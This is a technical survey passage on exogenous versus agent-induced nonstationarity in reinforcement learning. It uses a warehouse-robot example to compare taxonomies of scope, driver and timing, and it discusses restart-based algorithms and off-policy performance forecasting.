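# Exogenous and agent-induced nonstationarity in reinforcement learning

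## What it means for an environment to change, and for an agent to change it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Most of its theory assumes that the world around the program follows fixed rules, but few real settings stay fixed for long. Prices move, machines wear out, and customers change their habits. Researchers call such a change in the rules *nonstationarity*. The change is exogenous if it would have been the same whatever the program did, and agent-induced if it depends on the program's past actions or on the strategy it has deployed. The difference matters in practice because a program that treats damage it caused as exogenous will keep causing it.

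A wheeled robot fetches crates in an unheated warehouse. Each winter, frost and damp make the concrete floor slippery, whether or not the robot moves. The robot's wheels also polish the floor, especially where it brakes hard. Both changes make the robot skid more, and nobody could tell from the skidding alone which change caused it.

### The decision problem and its rules

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision maker the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and wheels. At each time step t, the agent receives a *state*, which describes the current situation, such as where the robot is, what it carries and how full its battery is. The agent then picks an *action*, such as driving on or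 braking hard. One step later, it receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

Some tasks break naturally into separate runs that each start afresh, like games of chess. Such a run is an *episode*. A robot on duty for years has no such breaks. In both cases the agent tries to maximise the expected *return*, which for an unending task is

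Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is worth about 39% of the same reward on the next step.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor, a transition function p(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s,a) that gives the expected reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Much of what follows concerns states that leave some of this information out.

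An MDP is stationary if p and r are the same at every time step. If the transition function varies, it needs a time index, pₜ(s'|s,a). *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the distinction between time-homogeneous and time-dependent rules. Statisticians use a stronger definition, under which a process is stationary if its joint probabilities stay the same when the whole series is shifted in time. A robot that starts each morning at its charger and then wanders through the building fails the statistical definition because the probability of finding it in a given place changes over the day, even though its rules never vary. In reinforcement learning, "stationary" means that the environment is fixed, so a given policy has the same expected performance whenever one runs it (Chandak,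 Shankar and colleagues, 2023, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*).

### Changes of state, of rules and of data

Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery that is either high or low. When the robot searches for cans on a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. The robot drains the battery and is worse off for it, but α stays constant. The state changes under fixed rules, so an MDP can describe it.

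Winter, by contrast, changes the transition function p. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when the warehouse robot stops hard in front of a shelf, it skids 2% of the time on a mild day and 10% of the time on a freezing one. The robot's state (its aisle, load and charge) and its action are the same on both days.

Now suppose the floor never changes at all, but the robot learns that the east aisle is the shorter way and starts to use it. Its log fills up with records from the east aisle, where the corners are tighter, and the share of skids in the log goes up. The probability that a given step produces a particular record is

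d(s) · π(a|s) · p(s'|s,a)

where d(s) is how often the robot visits state s. Learning alters π, and through π it alters d. The last factor has stayed put. Wibowo and colleagues accordingly refuse to count such mismatches in the data as changes in the environment, and Chandak and colleagues call them artefacts of the learning algorithm, along with the moving targets that many algorithms set themselves when they estimate how good a state is.

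Definitions of stationarity differ. *Where to Intervene* (2025), a paper on selecting actions in deep reinforcement learning, requires a fixed policy as well as fixed dynamics and rewards, so under its definition every policy update is a source of nonstationarity. Sutton and Barto note that even in a stationary task, the learner faces decisions that change as its own policy changes. This effect can be harmful. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl and colleagues (2020) imitated it with an image classifier to avoid the complications of reinforcement learning. For the first 1,000 passes of training, they altered the data in one of three ways (a changing dataset size, wrong labels, or noisy labels), then trained on the full, clean set. Accuracy on the training images ended up almost the same as without the disturbance, but accuracy on new images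 was significantly lower in all three cases.

Engineers therefore have good reason to care about shifting data. But it is a different problem from a change in the rules, because the solution is to change the learner, and knowing more about the floor would not help. We consider only changes in the rules here.

### The variable left out of the state

The robot drains its battery and wears the floor smooth, and both affect what happens next. The only formal difference is that the state includes the battery level but not the floor's condition. An agent can therefore change the rules only if the state description omits some quantity that the agent's actions alter and that affects transitions or rewards. If the robot had a gauge for the floor's wear and its reading were added to the state, the apparent changes in the rules would become ordinary changes of state.

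Time can be moved into the state in the same way. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020), a survey of learning that never stops, states this as a duality. If an MDP's transitions p(s'|s,a,t) and rewards r(s,a,t) depend on time, we can define a larger state ŝ = [s, t] and let the agent go on seeing only s. The new transition function p(ŝ'|ŝ,a) equals p(s'|s,a,t) when the time in ŝ' is t + 1, and zero otherwise. Because time is now part of the state, the transition and reward functions are fixed. The agent therefore faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), a stationary problem in which it sees only an observation and has to infer the rest of the state.

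The hidden part of the state may only need to be a clock for the frost, at least if winters follow the calendar. A clock isn't enough for the wear, because two identical warehouses can show the same date and have the robot in the same spot, yet have different floors because one robot has braked hard far more often. The hidden part of the state has to be the wear itself, or a record of the actions that produced it. Khetarpal and colleagues also assert the converse of their duality, that any POMDP can be treated as a nonstationary MDP because observation and time together always determine the state. This is true along a single run but fails across runs with different actions, which are the runs one has to compare to see that an agent has changed its environment.

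Let x be 1 on a freezing day and 0 on a mild one, and let w measure wear, rising by one unit for every thousand hard stops. Say that a hard stop ends in a skid with probability

0.02 + 0.08x + 0.01w

for moderate wear. After 5,000 hard stops the robot skids 7% of the time on mild days and 15% on freezing ones. To an agent that sees neither x nor w, this looks like one skid rate that wanders about.

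An exercise by Sutton and Barto shows how much reward an agent can lose when a variable is hidden from it. A gambler chooses between two levers, and each round is one of two kinds with equal probability. The levers pay 0.1 and 0.2 on average in the first kind, and 0.9 and 0.8 in the second. A gambler who can't tell which kind of round it is earns 0.5 on average, whatever the strategy. One who can tell pulls the better lever each time and earns 0.55 on average.

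Nonstationarity is therefore relative to a description. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) illustrate this in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* with a two-lever bandit, a decision problem with levers to choose from and no state. One lever pays out with probability 0.8 on every round, while the other's success probability is redrawn each round as 0 or 1 with equal chance. The bandit changes constantly if we track that probability, but if we average over it, the second lever always pays out half the time. The payouts are the same under both descriptions. They propose defining nonstationarity from the reward sequence alone, without reference to hidden probabilities. The other way to remove the ambiguity is to fix the state description before asking whether the rules change, which is more convenient when the question is what the agent has left out.

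Sometimes the omission is the whole story, and nothing physical has changed. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents whose commands take effect only after some steps. Suppose the robot's wheels respond to a command three steps late. What happens next depends on the current position and on the command b from three steps ago. An agent that ignores its recent commands sees instead

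P(s'|s,a) = Σ P(b|s,a) · p(s'|s,b), summed over b

in which the current command a matters only as a hint about the older one. The factor P(b|s,a) depends on how the robot has been driving. If it takes to ordering more left turns, the same command at the same spot begins to end in a left turn more often, and the warehouse seems to react to it. Liotet classes this as change that the agent brings about, since the agent chose the pending commands and its ignorance of them creates the appearance. The drift is also smooth, because the list of pending commands at one step shares all but one entry with the list at the next.

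The remedy here is to include the last few commands in the state, but this can make the state space very large. With five possible commands and a delay of ten steps, each position on the floor has nearly ten million possible command histories, which is one reason to look for policies that don't need them. More generally, an agent may be unable to keep everything relevant in its state. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, link this to the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the environment is too complex for the agent to model, so that even a stationary world can look nonstationary to the agent.

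### Why one large stationary problem is not a way out

If every change of rules disappears once the state is rich enough, the distinction between exogenous and agent-induced change might seem to be only a choice of how to describe the problem. One could include the weather, the wear and the calendar in a single POMDP, treat the robot's whole working life as one episode, and apply the standard methods for continuing tasks.

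Chandak and colleagues consider this "mega" POMDP and reject it as a working method. The standard methods for unending tasks rely on *ergodicity*, which implies that the agent can always get back to every state. In their example of automated healthcare, the record is one long history of public health, and nobody can revisit past years. After the change of variables, a state [s, t] contains the clock and can never occur twice, so an agent cannot learn what happens there through repeated visits. Wear causes the same problem, since w only goes up. The methods also assume that the agent observes the true state and that its data come from a settled long-run pattern of visits, and neither holds for the robot.

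Besides slowing down learning, an irreversible state can make the average over many agents a poor guide to what happens to any one of them over time. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over single trips, the direct route scores higher, with about 89 points against 80. Yet a robot that always takes it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 trips, and it cannot recover once destroyed.

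The objection is weaker for some changes than for others. Baumann and colleagues point out that the best policy will settle into a regular long-run pattern as long as the agent can leave each state and return to the good part of the environment, even if it cannot reach every state from every other. A frozen floor meets this condition because it thaws in spring and freezes again the next winter, and a robot with a thermometer could reasonably treat temperature as part of the state. A polished floor does not meet it unless somebody lays a new one. Liotet similarly distinguishes chess, where a player can start another game from the same position, from financial trading, where the same market never returns.

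Khetarpal and colleagues prefer the large stationary problem for proofs of convergence, because the whole system then has a well-defined long-run behaviour. But learning from a single actual history requires a further assumption to make up for the missing repetitions. Chandak and colleagues base their estimation method on the assumption that the rules may change but the way they change is fixed.

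### The counterfactual test

Change in an environment is exogenous if the sequence of rules would have been the same had the agent acted differently, and agent-induced if the sequence would have been different.

A gentler robot in the same warehouse over the same years might make 1,000 hard stops where the first made 5,000. Its chance of skidding on a hard stop would be 3% on mild days and 11% on freezing days, compared with 7% and 15% for the first robot. The eight-point gap between mild and freezing days is the same for both robots, so it is exogenous. The four-point gap between the robots is agent-induced. The floor undergoes hybrid change because it has both kinds. Since weather is partly random, "the same sequence" has to mean that each possible sequence has the same probability for both robots, not that both get an identical run of cold days.

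Dietterich and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that makes the test exact once the hidden variables are written into the state. Split the state into two parts, x and e. The part x is exogenous if the transition function factors as

P(e', x' | e, x, a) = P(x'|x) · P(e'|x, e, a)

In the warehouse, x is the weather, and e is the robot's position, load and charge, plus the wear. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's and not on anything the robot does, but it can affect everything else, so an exogenous component can still be relevant. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) also study state components that change independently of the agent's actions, and observe that these components account for most of the randomness in many practical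 systems.

Chandak and colleagues give a version for whole episodes. Each episode i has its own rules Mᵢ, and h is the full record of what the agent saw and did during that episode. The next episode's rules are drawn from the distribution Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ, h). If that distribution does not depend on h, the change is exogenous, which they call *passive*. Otherwise, the agent contributes to the change.

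"Acted differently" has to cover more than physical contact. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines "endogenous" nonstationarity as a shift in transitions or rewards that follows from deploying a policy, because people, institutions and other algorithms observe the policy and adapt to it. Warehouse staff cause this kind of shift when they learn that the robot always yields and start to walk in front of it. The worn floor falls outside the definition because it involves no such adaptation, but the counterfactual question covers both cases.

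If the floor keeps changing while the robot is switched off, some of the change is exogenous. Liu and colleagues recall that the mathematician Peter Whittle described his "restless" bandits similarly, as objects that keep changing state when nobody operates them. But this test doesn't show how much of the change is exogenous. Frost could keep damaging the floor of an empty warehouse even if the robot's wheels had caused most of the damage.

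## Classifying change by what changes, what drives it and when it happens

Frost and a polished floor have different causes but the same effect on the robot. Other changes affect it in very different ways. A manager may decide that careful deliveries now matter more than fast ones, or a technician may replace the robot's camera overnight. Cause alone is too coarse to sort such cases, so researchers classify a change by its *driver* (what causes it, and in particular whether the agent contributes), its *scope* (which part of the decision problem changes) and its *timing* (when and how the change unfolds).

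The survey by Khetarpal and colleagues has two formal dimensions, scope and driver, and handles timing through separate assumptions. Two classifications from 2026 keep scope and timing but omit the driver, so they can give the same label to frost, which occurs regardless of what the agent does, and wear, which the agent causes.

### Scope

Khetarpal and colleagues begin with the most general problem they can write, in which every component may depend on time:

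⟨S(t), A(t), r(t), p(t), x(t), O(t)⟩

Here S and A are the sets of states and actions, r and p are the reward and transition functions, O is the set of possible observations, and x is the function that turns a state into an observation. The scope, α, is the set of components that change:

α ⊆ {S, A, r, p, x, O}

A component belongs to α if it differs between some pair of times, so the transition function belongs to α if p(t) ≠ p(t') for some t and t'. Frost gives α = {p}. Dirt on the camera lens gives α = {x}, because the warehouse behaves as before but looks different. If a technician fits a lifting arm, the robot gains new actions and can reach new states, so α = {S, A, p}.

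Most researchers let only the reward function r and the transition function p change. Khetarpal and colleagues found much less work on problems where the actions or observations change, and knew of no method for problems where everything can change at once.

Wibowo and colleagues instead split one step of interaction into five mechanisms: the distribution of starting states, the observation function, the transitions, the rewards and the *policy implementation*. The policy implementation changes when the same learned parameters start producing different actions, for instance because an engineer has stored them at lower numerical precision or moved them to other hardware. The policy implementation arguably belongs to the environment under Sutton and Barto's rule. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested a change in the observation function or the policy implementation, so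 the gap in the literature seems to remain.

Movement in the environment does not by itself put a component in the scope of change. Wibowo and colleagues imagine obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent sees something different at each step, but the transition function stays the same. It would change only if the obstacles began to move differently, such as at random or two cells at a time.

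An agent also can't always infer the scope of a change from its observations. In another of their examples, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and someone has mirrored the camera image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods, although two components have changed. It might detect the change only when it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

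### Driver

The driver, β, takes one of four values. Let f(i,t) stand for any component that may change, with i as its input. For the transition function, i is a state and an action. Khetarpal and colleagues define the values as follows:

- Stationary: E[f(i,t)] = E[f(i,t')] for every input i and all times t' > t.
- Passive: wherever these expectations differ, the size of the difference, |E[f(i,t)] − E[f(i,t')]|, is independent of the action a, for all actions, times and inputs.
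- Active: wherever they differ, the size of the difference depends on a, again for all actions, times and inputs.
- Hybrid: the difference is independent of a for some actions, times and inputs, and depends on a for others.

Passive change is what we have been calling exogenous, and active change is agent-induced.

A driver can be stationary even when the rules vary, because the condition compares expected rules. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot each morning to one of three warehouses, chosen at random. The floors differ, so the rules vary from day to day. But the expected rules for any future day are always the same mixture of the three, so the driver is stationary.

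These definitions are weakest in their reliance on a single action a. The difference between two expectations is a number, so "independent of a" must mean that this number is the same whichever action the agent takes. The definition doesn't specify when the agent takes it. In principle, it still classifies the polished floor's wear as active, because one hard stop raises the chance of a later skid by 0.00001, which is not zero. In practice, nobody could detect so small an effect without comparing thousands of hard stops with thousands of gentler ones.

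Some effects of an agent's actions can't be detected by looking at each action separately. Suppose the staff move a stack of pallets whenever the robot has used different doors on two successive trips, and the robot chooses between two doors by a fair coin toss each time. Whichever door it picks on a given trip, the chance that the pallets move is one half. The change is therefore independent of each action, even though the two actions together determine it.

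An agent's whole policy can also affect its environment through actions the agent never takes. Suppose a shop publicly commits its pricing program to matching any discount. Competitors may then see no point in discounting, so the program never has to match anything and charges the same price every day. A program without this commitment might also charge that price every day while competitors undercut it. The two programs take the same actions, but their competitors behave differently because only the first program would match a discount.

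The phrase "for all" also causes a problem. If each action, taken separately, must contribute to the change, hardly any real case is purely active, because an agent usually has some actions that make no difference. A floor that only the robot wears down could then count as hybrid, even in a warehouse with no frost.

### The latent-variable form

Khetarpal and colleagues also describe the driver in a clearer way. Let z be a *latent task variable*, a hidden quantity that fixes which rules are in force. In the warehouse, z would hold the temperature and the wear. The question is then what the next value, z', depends on:

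- Stationary: each z comes from a fixed distribution p(z).
- Passive: z' follows p(z'|z).
- Active: z' follows p(z'|s,a,z).

In the hybrid case, one part of z moves by itself and another part responds to the agent, as temperature and wear do.

This version handles long histories because z can record their effects. Each hard stop adds a little wear, and z holds the total when the robot next brakes. To cover the pallets, z has to include the last door the robot used. The pricing program is harder to cover. We could include the competitors' beliefs about the program in z, but if they formed those beliefs by reading its published terms, no state or action of the program explains them. The distribution of z' then depends on the policy itself, and we have to write it as p(z'|z,π).

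A long memory in the environment does not by itself implicate the agent. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a task variable ω whose next value depends on all its earlier ones:

ωₕ₊₁ ~ ρ(ωₕ₊₁ | ω₀, ω₁, …, ωₕ)

No action appears on the right-hand side, so the change is exogenous no matter how far back the dependence goes. For example, ground can stay frozen because the past month was cold.

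The agent's history can also matter while the rules stay fixed. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) separates nonstationarity from *path dependence*, in which earlier actions affect what the agent can observe later. For example, a robot that never enters the west aisle will never find out how slippery the floor is there, but its choices have not changed the floor.

Khetarpal and colleagues use z to sort models that other researchers had proposed separately. They class two as stationary. In a *multi-task MDP*, the agent faces many tasks drawn from one fixed distribution. In a *hidden-parameter MDP*, an unseen quantity, such as the weight of the robot's load, determines the transitions and rewards. Two other models also allow passive change. In a *hidden-mode MDP*, the environment switches among modes according to p(z'|z). In a *dynamic-parameter MDP*, the hidden parameter changes over time.

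Only two of the classified models cover all four drivers. One is the *mixed-observability MDP*, in which the agent sees part of the state and its actions may affect the hidden part. The other is the *active Markov game*, in which several agents keep learning alongside one another. A model that covers a driver allows but does not require that kind of change, so an active Markov game in which no agent learns is a stationary problem.

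By their account, the clear majority of experiments in continual reinforcement learning used passive change, while hybrid change seemed most representative of real applications. If that is right, good results in the literature are rather weak evidence of how a method will perform once its own actions start to change how the environment behaves.

### Timing

If the rules could change in any way at all, past experience would give no consistent signal and there would be nothing to learn. Theorists therefore restrict how the rules may move. One restriction, *Lipschitz continuity*, is a speed limit:

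|f(i,t) − f(i,t')| ≤ C|t − t'|

for every input i and some constant C that does not depend on time. If the chance of a skid rises from 2% to 10% over 80 days in equal steps, C is 0.001 per day. If the same rise happens overnight, C has to be at least 0.08.

For sudden changes, a *piecewise* description is more natural. The rules are f₀ until time t₀, then f₁ until t₁, and so on, with no change in between. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) defines its problem this way, with transitions Pᵢ and rewards Rᵢ that switch at the same moments Tᵢ. These moments are given in the formula, but their cause is not. The switches could happen on fixed dates, or the robot could cause them, for example if a supervisor lays a new floor after the robot's hundredth skid.

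A *variation budget* limits the total amount of change and leaves its pace open. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give a version of it in their survey of agents that keep their parameters fixed and adapt only through the record of experience they receive as input:

B = Σ (‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖ + ‖Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁‖), summed over t = 2, …, T

The double bars stand for the largest change in any entry. The overnight freeze and the 80-day freeze each use up 0.08 of the budget B, even though their Lipschitz constants differ. Repeated changes also count every time they occur. Ten winters, each with a freeze and a thaw, use up 1.6, although a robot that remembers the first winter may have nothing left to learn from the other nine.

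Both measures are awkward for agent-induced change because they then depend on the agent's behaviour as well as the environment. At 100 hard stops a day, wear raises the chance of a skid by 0.001 per day. At 1,000 a day, it raises the chance by 0.01 per day. The robot that made 5,000 hard stops used up 0.05 of the budget through wear, while the gentler robot, which made 1,000, used up 0.01. A guarantee that a method does well whenever B is small is therefore weaker than it seems, since the method's own behaviour helps to determine B.

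Terms like "gradual" are less settled than the formulas. In prediction from data streams, a change in the process that generates the data is called *concept drift*. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) reserves "gradual" for a slow handover during which old and new conditions overlap. It uses "incremental" for movement through intermediate stages, which most reinforcement learning papers call gradual. It lists recurring drift as a further type, but change at any speed can recur. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), a hidden parameter drifts slowly and may return to earlier values, so the dynamics are both gradual and recurring.

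Whether the rules change between episodes or within them also matters. If they change only between episodes, every episode is a stationary problem. In *Wavelet Predictive Representations*, they change within episodes and at irregular intervals, so the agent can't use the start of an episode as a cue that they have changed. Run and Ding add that a benchmark is much easier if it clears the agent's record at each change, because the agent then only has to learn the new task quickly. If the record contains both old and new evidence, the agent has to work out which still holds.

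Agent-induced change also varies in the delay between an action and the response. The floor wears a little with every stop, but warehouse staff need weeks of encounters to learn that the robot always yields. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* contrasts AI systems, which developers can update in days, with skills, routines and laws, which take weeks to years to change. The latent-variable form can express a delay only if z also stores the responses still to come. A response that arrives a year after the action will probably look exogenous to anyone who has only the last month's data.

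### Where the classifications of 2026 disagree

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four ways in which the world changes for an agent after deployment:

- Action-induced nonstationarity, as when a recommender's repeated suggestions alter what its users like.
- Changes in environment dynamics, from factors outside the agent's control, such as seasons and market shifts.
- Evolving goals, as when the people in charge revise their priorities and with them the reward function.
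- Emergent novelty, meaning sequences of actions and observations unlike anything in training.

An environment can be defined without an MDP, as a function e(h, a) that takes the entire history h of actions and observations, plus the next action a, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. After a history hₜ, the agent faces the environment e(hₜ·h, a), where hₜ·h is hₜ followed by the history h since then. No history ever repeats, so each one in effect produces a new environment.

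This formalism keeps all the information in long histories and handles the two-door puzzle, but it counts too much as "action-induced". A robot changes e(hₜ·h, a) by draining its battery as well as by wearing out the floor. Behdin and colleagues use the ride-sharing company Lyft as their main example because assigning a driver to a rider moves the driver and so affects which matches are possible next. But if the state includes the drivers' positions, this is an ordinary change of state under fixed rules.

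The four items also classify change by different criteria. The first two are drivers. Evolving goals concern scope, since the reward changes, and emergent novelty concerns what the agent has experienced so far. One case can easily fall under two headings, or under the wrong one. For example, Behdin and colleagues put ageing hardware among the factors outside the agent's control, but a robot's motors will usually age faster if it drives roughly.

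*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* takes a much narrower view. In symbols, its endogenous nonstationarity means that deploying a policy π makes

P_π(s'|s,a) ≠ P(s'|s,a) or R_π(s,a) ≠ R(s,a)

through the best responses of other actors. The subscript covers the whole policy, so the definition captures the pricing program that never has to carry out its threat. But the inequality compares a world with π to a world without it, and contains no time index. If everyone adjusted to π on the first day and nobody changed again, the agent would face fixed rules from then on, and the definition would still apply. It describes dependence on the policy more than change over time, and the two coincide only while people are still adjusting or the policy keeps being revised.

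The paper's examples also go beyond its definition. One of its examples of a response to a deployed system is that people who navigate by satellite have weaker mental maps. The system causes this change, but losing a skill through disuse is hardly a best response.

Run and Ding classify a setting by what changes, how the change unfolds and how easily the agent can observe it. They combine these into a label such as "reward/abrupt/partial", for a sudden change of reward that the agent can infer only from experience. Observability is a useful addition, because an agent that is told about a change has a much easier task than one that must infer it from its mistakes. But none of the three axes covers the cause of the change. Their formal setting is a sequence of decision processes indexed by time, and nothing in it links the next process to the agent's actions. Frost, which the agent doesn't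 cause, and wheel wear, which it does, could therefore both be labelled "dynamics/gradual/partial".

One of Run and Ding's patterns of timing also describes what drives the change. It covers changes that are adversarial or strategically timed, and someone who times a change strategically has to watch the agent or at least predict its behavior.

The lists disagree less about changed goals than they appear to. Khetarpal and colleagues, Wibowo and colleagues, and Run and Ding all treat a changed goal as a change in the reward function, while Behdin and colleagues give it its own category because people usually impose it from outside. However, people may also revise a goal because of what the agent did. Whether the reward function changes also depends on what the state includes. If the robot reads the current goal from a display and the display is part of its state, the reward function stays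 the same when the goal changes. Run and Ding make a similar point about benchmarks that announce every change with a clean signal, where success mostly shows that the agent can follow the signal.

The classifications disagree more about whether new situations count as nonstationarity. Behdin and colleagues count them, and Run and Ding include a pattern called "expanding support" for tasks, observations or actions that were absent from the agent's early experience. Wibowo and colleagues exclude new situations that result only from the agent's learning, as does the definition used in this report.

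Such cases are still worth tracking. Cossu and colleagues distinguish *real drift*, in which the correct answer for a familiar input changes, from *virtual drift*, in which the inputs change but the old answers remain correct. A learner should discard some of what it knows after real drift, but keep all of it and add more after virtual drift. They also describe a "zoom-in" drift, in which once-rare inputs become common and reveal how imprecise the learner's knowledge of them was. The robot that took to using the east aisle caused this kind of drift in its own log.

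### Eight cases

The table below classifies eight cases by scope, driver and timing. Six are fairly clear, and two are harder. In one, a manager restricts braking after the robot has hurt someone. What drove the change depends on whether the restriction would have come without the accident, which can't be determined from the accident's date. The other is the ride-sharing case, where the facts are not in dispute but the classification depends on what the state includes.

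| Case | Scope | Driver | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost makes the warehouse floor slippery | Transitions | Exogenous | Gradual; recurs each winter |
| The robot's wheels polish the floor | Transitions | Agent-induced | Gradual; starts at once, builds up with each hard stop and does not reverse |
| Rush hours alter traffic and demand for a taxi-driving agent | Transitions and rewards | Exogenous | Recurs every day |
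| A technician installs a camera that mirrors the image | Observation function | Exogenous | Abrupt |
| The tastes of a recommender's users shift | Transitions and rewards | Hybrid: its suggestions and outside fashions both play a part | Gradual; delayed response |
| Competitors retrain their pricing programs | Transitions and rewards | Hybrid: they react to the agent and to their own costs | Piecewise; responses within days or weeks |
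| Hard case: a manager restricts braking after an accident | Rewards if hard stops now carry a penalty; actions if the robot can no longer make them | Agent-induced if the accident prompted the restriction; exogenous if it was coming anyway | Abrupt; delayed response |
| Hard case: assigning a ride moves a driver across town | None if the state includes drivers' positions; otherwise transitions | None if the state includes drivers' positions; otherwise agent-induced | Begins at once; lasts until the driver moves on |

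## Changes the agent cannot influence

Frost is exogenous, so any robot sent to the warehouse would have faced the same winters. Engineers can therefore use one robot's log to work out how a different robot would have coped with the frost. This is harder when the robot itself has polished the floor, because a different robot would have left the floor in a different condition.

### Keeping up by forgetting

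The simplest response to changing rules is to rely less on old data. An agent can keep only its latest observations (a sliding window), give older ones less and less weight (discounting), or erase its estimates from time to time (a restart). Discounting works much like a window. If each observation counts η times as much as the one after it, the weights add up to 1/(1 − η), so η = 0.99 roughly corresponds to a window of 100 observations. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) analyses discounting through an effective window of this kind.

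An agent that forgets too slowly acts on outdated information, and one that forgets too fast never has enough data. Theorists measure the combined cost as *dynamic regret*, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for each episode's rules:

R = Σ [V*ₘ(s₁) − Vₘ(s₁)], summed over episodes m = 1, …, M

Here V*ₘ is the expected total reward of the best policy under the rules of episode m, Vₘ is that of the policy the agent used, and s₁ is the starting state.

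This benchmark is demanding because it switches policy immediately and without penalty whenever the rules change. It makes sense only if the change is exogenous. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), which analyses how to optimise a function that keeps changing, assumes that the whole sequence of functions is fixed in advance. If the robot itself has ruined the floor, dynamic regret compares it with the best way to drive on a ruined floor and leaves out the harm done by ruining it, which policy regret is meant to count.

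A good example of a guarantee is the one for RestartQ-UCB, the restarting algorithm of *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020). With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T steps in all and a variation budget Δ (the total amount by which the rules change), its dynamic regret is at most of order

S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · Δ^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3)

up to logarithmic factors. Per step, the loss shrinks in proportion to (Δ/T)^(1/3). If the rules change by the same total amount over a run eight times as long, the average loss per step halves.

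The exponents come from balancing two sources of regret. Suppose the agent restarts every L steps. Relearning adds about √L regret per block, or T/√L over the whole run. Using outdated data within blocks adds about L·Δ over the run. The two are equal when L is about (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then about Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps and Δ = 1 should restart every 10,000 steps. With Δ = 8, it should restart every 2,500 steps, and its regret doubles. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower bound with the same exponents for linear bandits, a simpler problem without states, using an environment that switches to a new problem at the start of each block. No method of discarding old data can therefore improve on these exponents in the worst case.

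The guarantee is weak for change that never slows down. If the rules move by the same amount every year, Δ grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average loss stops shrinking. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* shows that, in its setting, no method can avoid regret of order T when the budget is of order T. The warehouse's yearly freeze and thaw use up the budget at a steady rate, so the bound guarantees little there, even for a robot that knows winters recur.

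The agent also needs to know the total budget Δ to choose its restart schedule. A version of the algorithm that doesn't need Δ has an additional regret term of order H^(3/4)T^(3/4), which dominates on long enough runs.

Scheduled restarts waste data too, as Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out. RestartQ-UCB forgets everything each time, even if nothing has changed. Their "partial" restart keeps the old value estimates and raises each one only as far as the variation budget allows the true value to have risen. Their "adaptive" restart compares what the agent can expect with and without a fresh start. Let n be the number of equal time windows left, C the agent's current reward per window, L its reward in a window spent learning, and B its best reward in any window so far. The agent restarts if

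n·C < L + (n − 1)·B

Suppose an agent now earns C = 50 per window. If it restarts, it expects to earn L = 20 in the first window and B = 90, its best reward so far, in each later one. With ten windows left, it restarts, because continuing would earn 500 and restarting would earn 20 + 9 × 90 = 830. With one window left, it continues, because restarting would earn only 20. This rule can fail if the environment has become permanently poorer, because a fresh start may then never bring the reward back to B.

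These changes cut the original algorithm's dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 91% in a "combination lock" environment, where rewards are hard to find. Both tests are small and artificial, but they suggest that an algorithm with a near-optimal worst-case bound can still be improved a lot in practice.

### Forecasting how well a policy will do

An agent that adapts only by forgetting old data always lags slightly behind the changes in its environment. If change is smooth and exogenous, the agent can prepare for it. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) does this with Prognosticator, an algorithm that searches for the policy predicted to perform best in the future.

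It first estimates how a candidate policy π would have done in each past episode, although the agent was following some other policy β at the time. For episode i, the estimate is

Ĵᵢ(π) = Σ ρₜ γᵗ Rₜ, summed over the steps t of the episode

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and ρₜ multiplies together the ratios π(a|s)/β(a|s) for all actions up to that step. This is *importance sampling*. Suppose each episode is a single trip, and the robot used to take the east aisle 20% of the time. To judge a policy that would take it 60% of the time, we count each east-aisle reward three times over and each other reward half (0.4/0.8). On average, this gives what the new policy would have earned.

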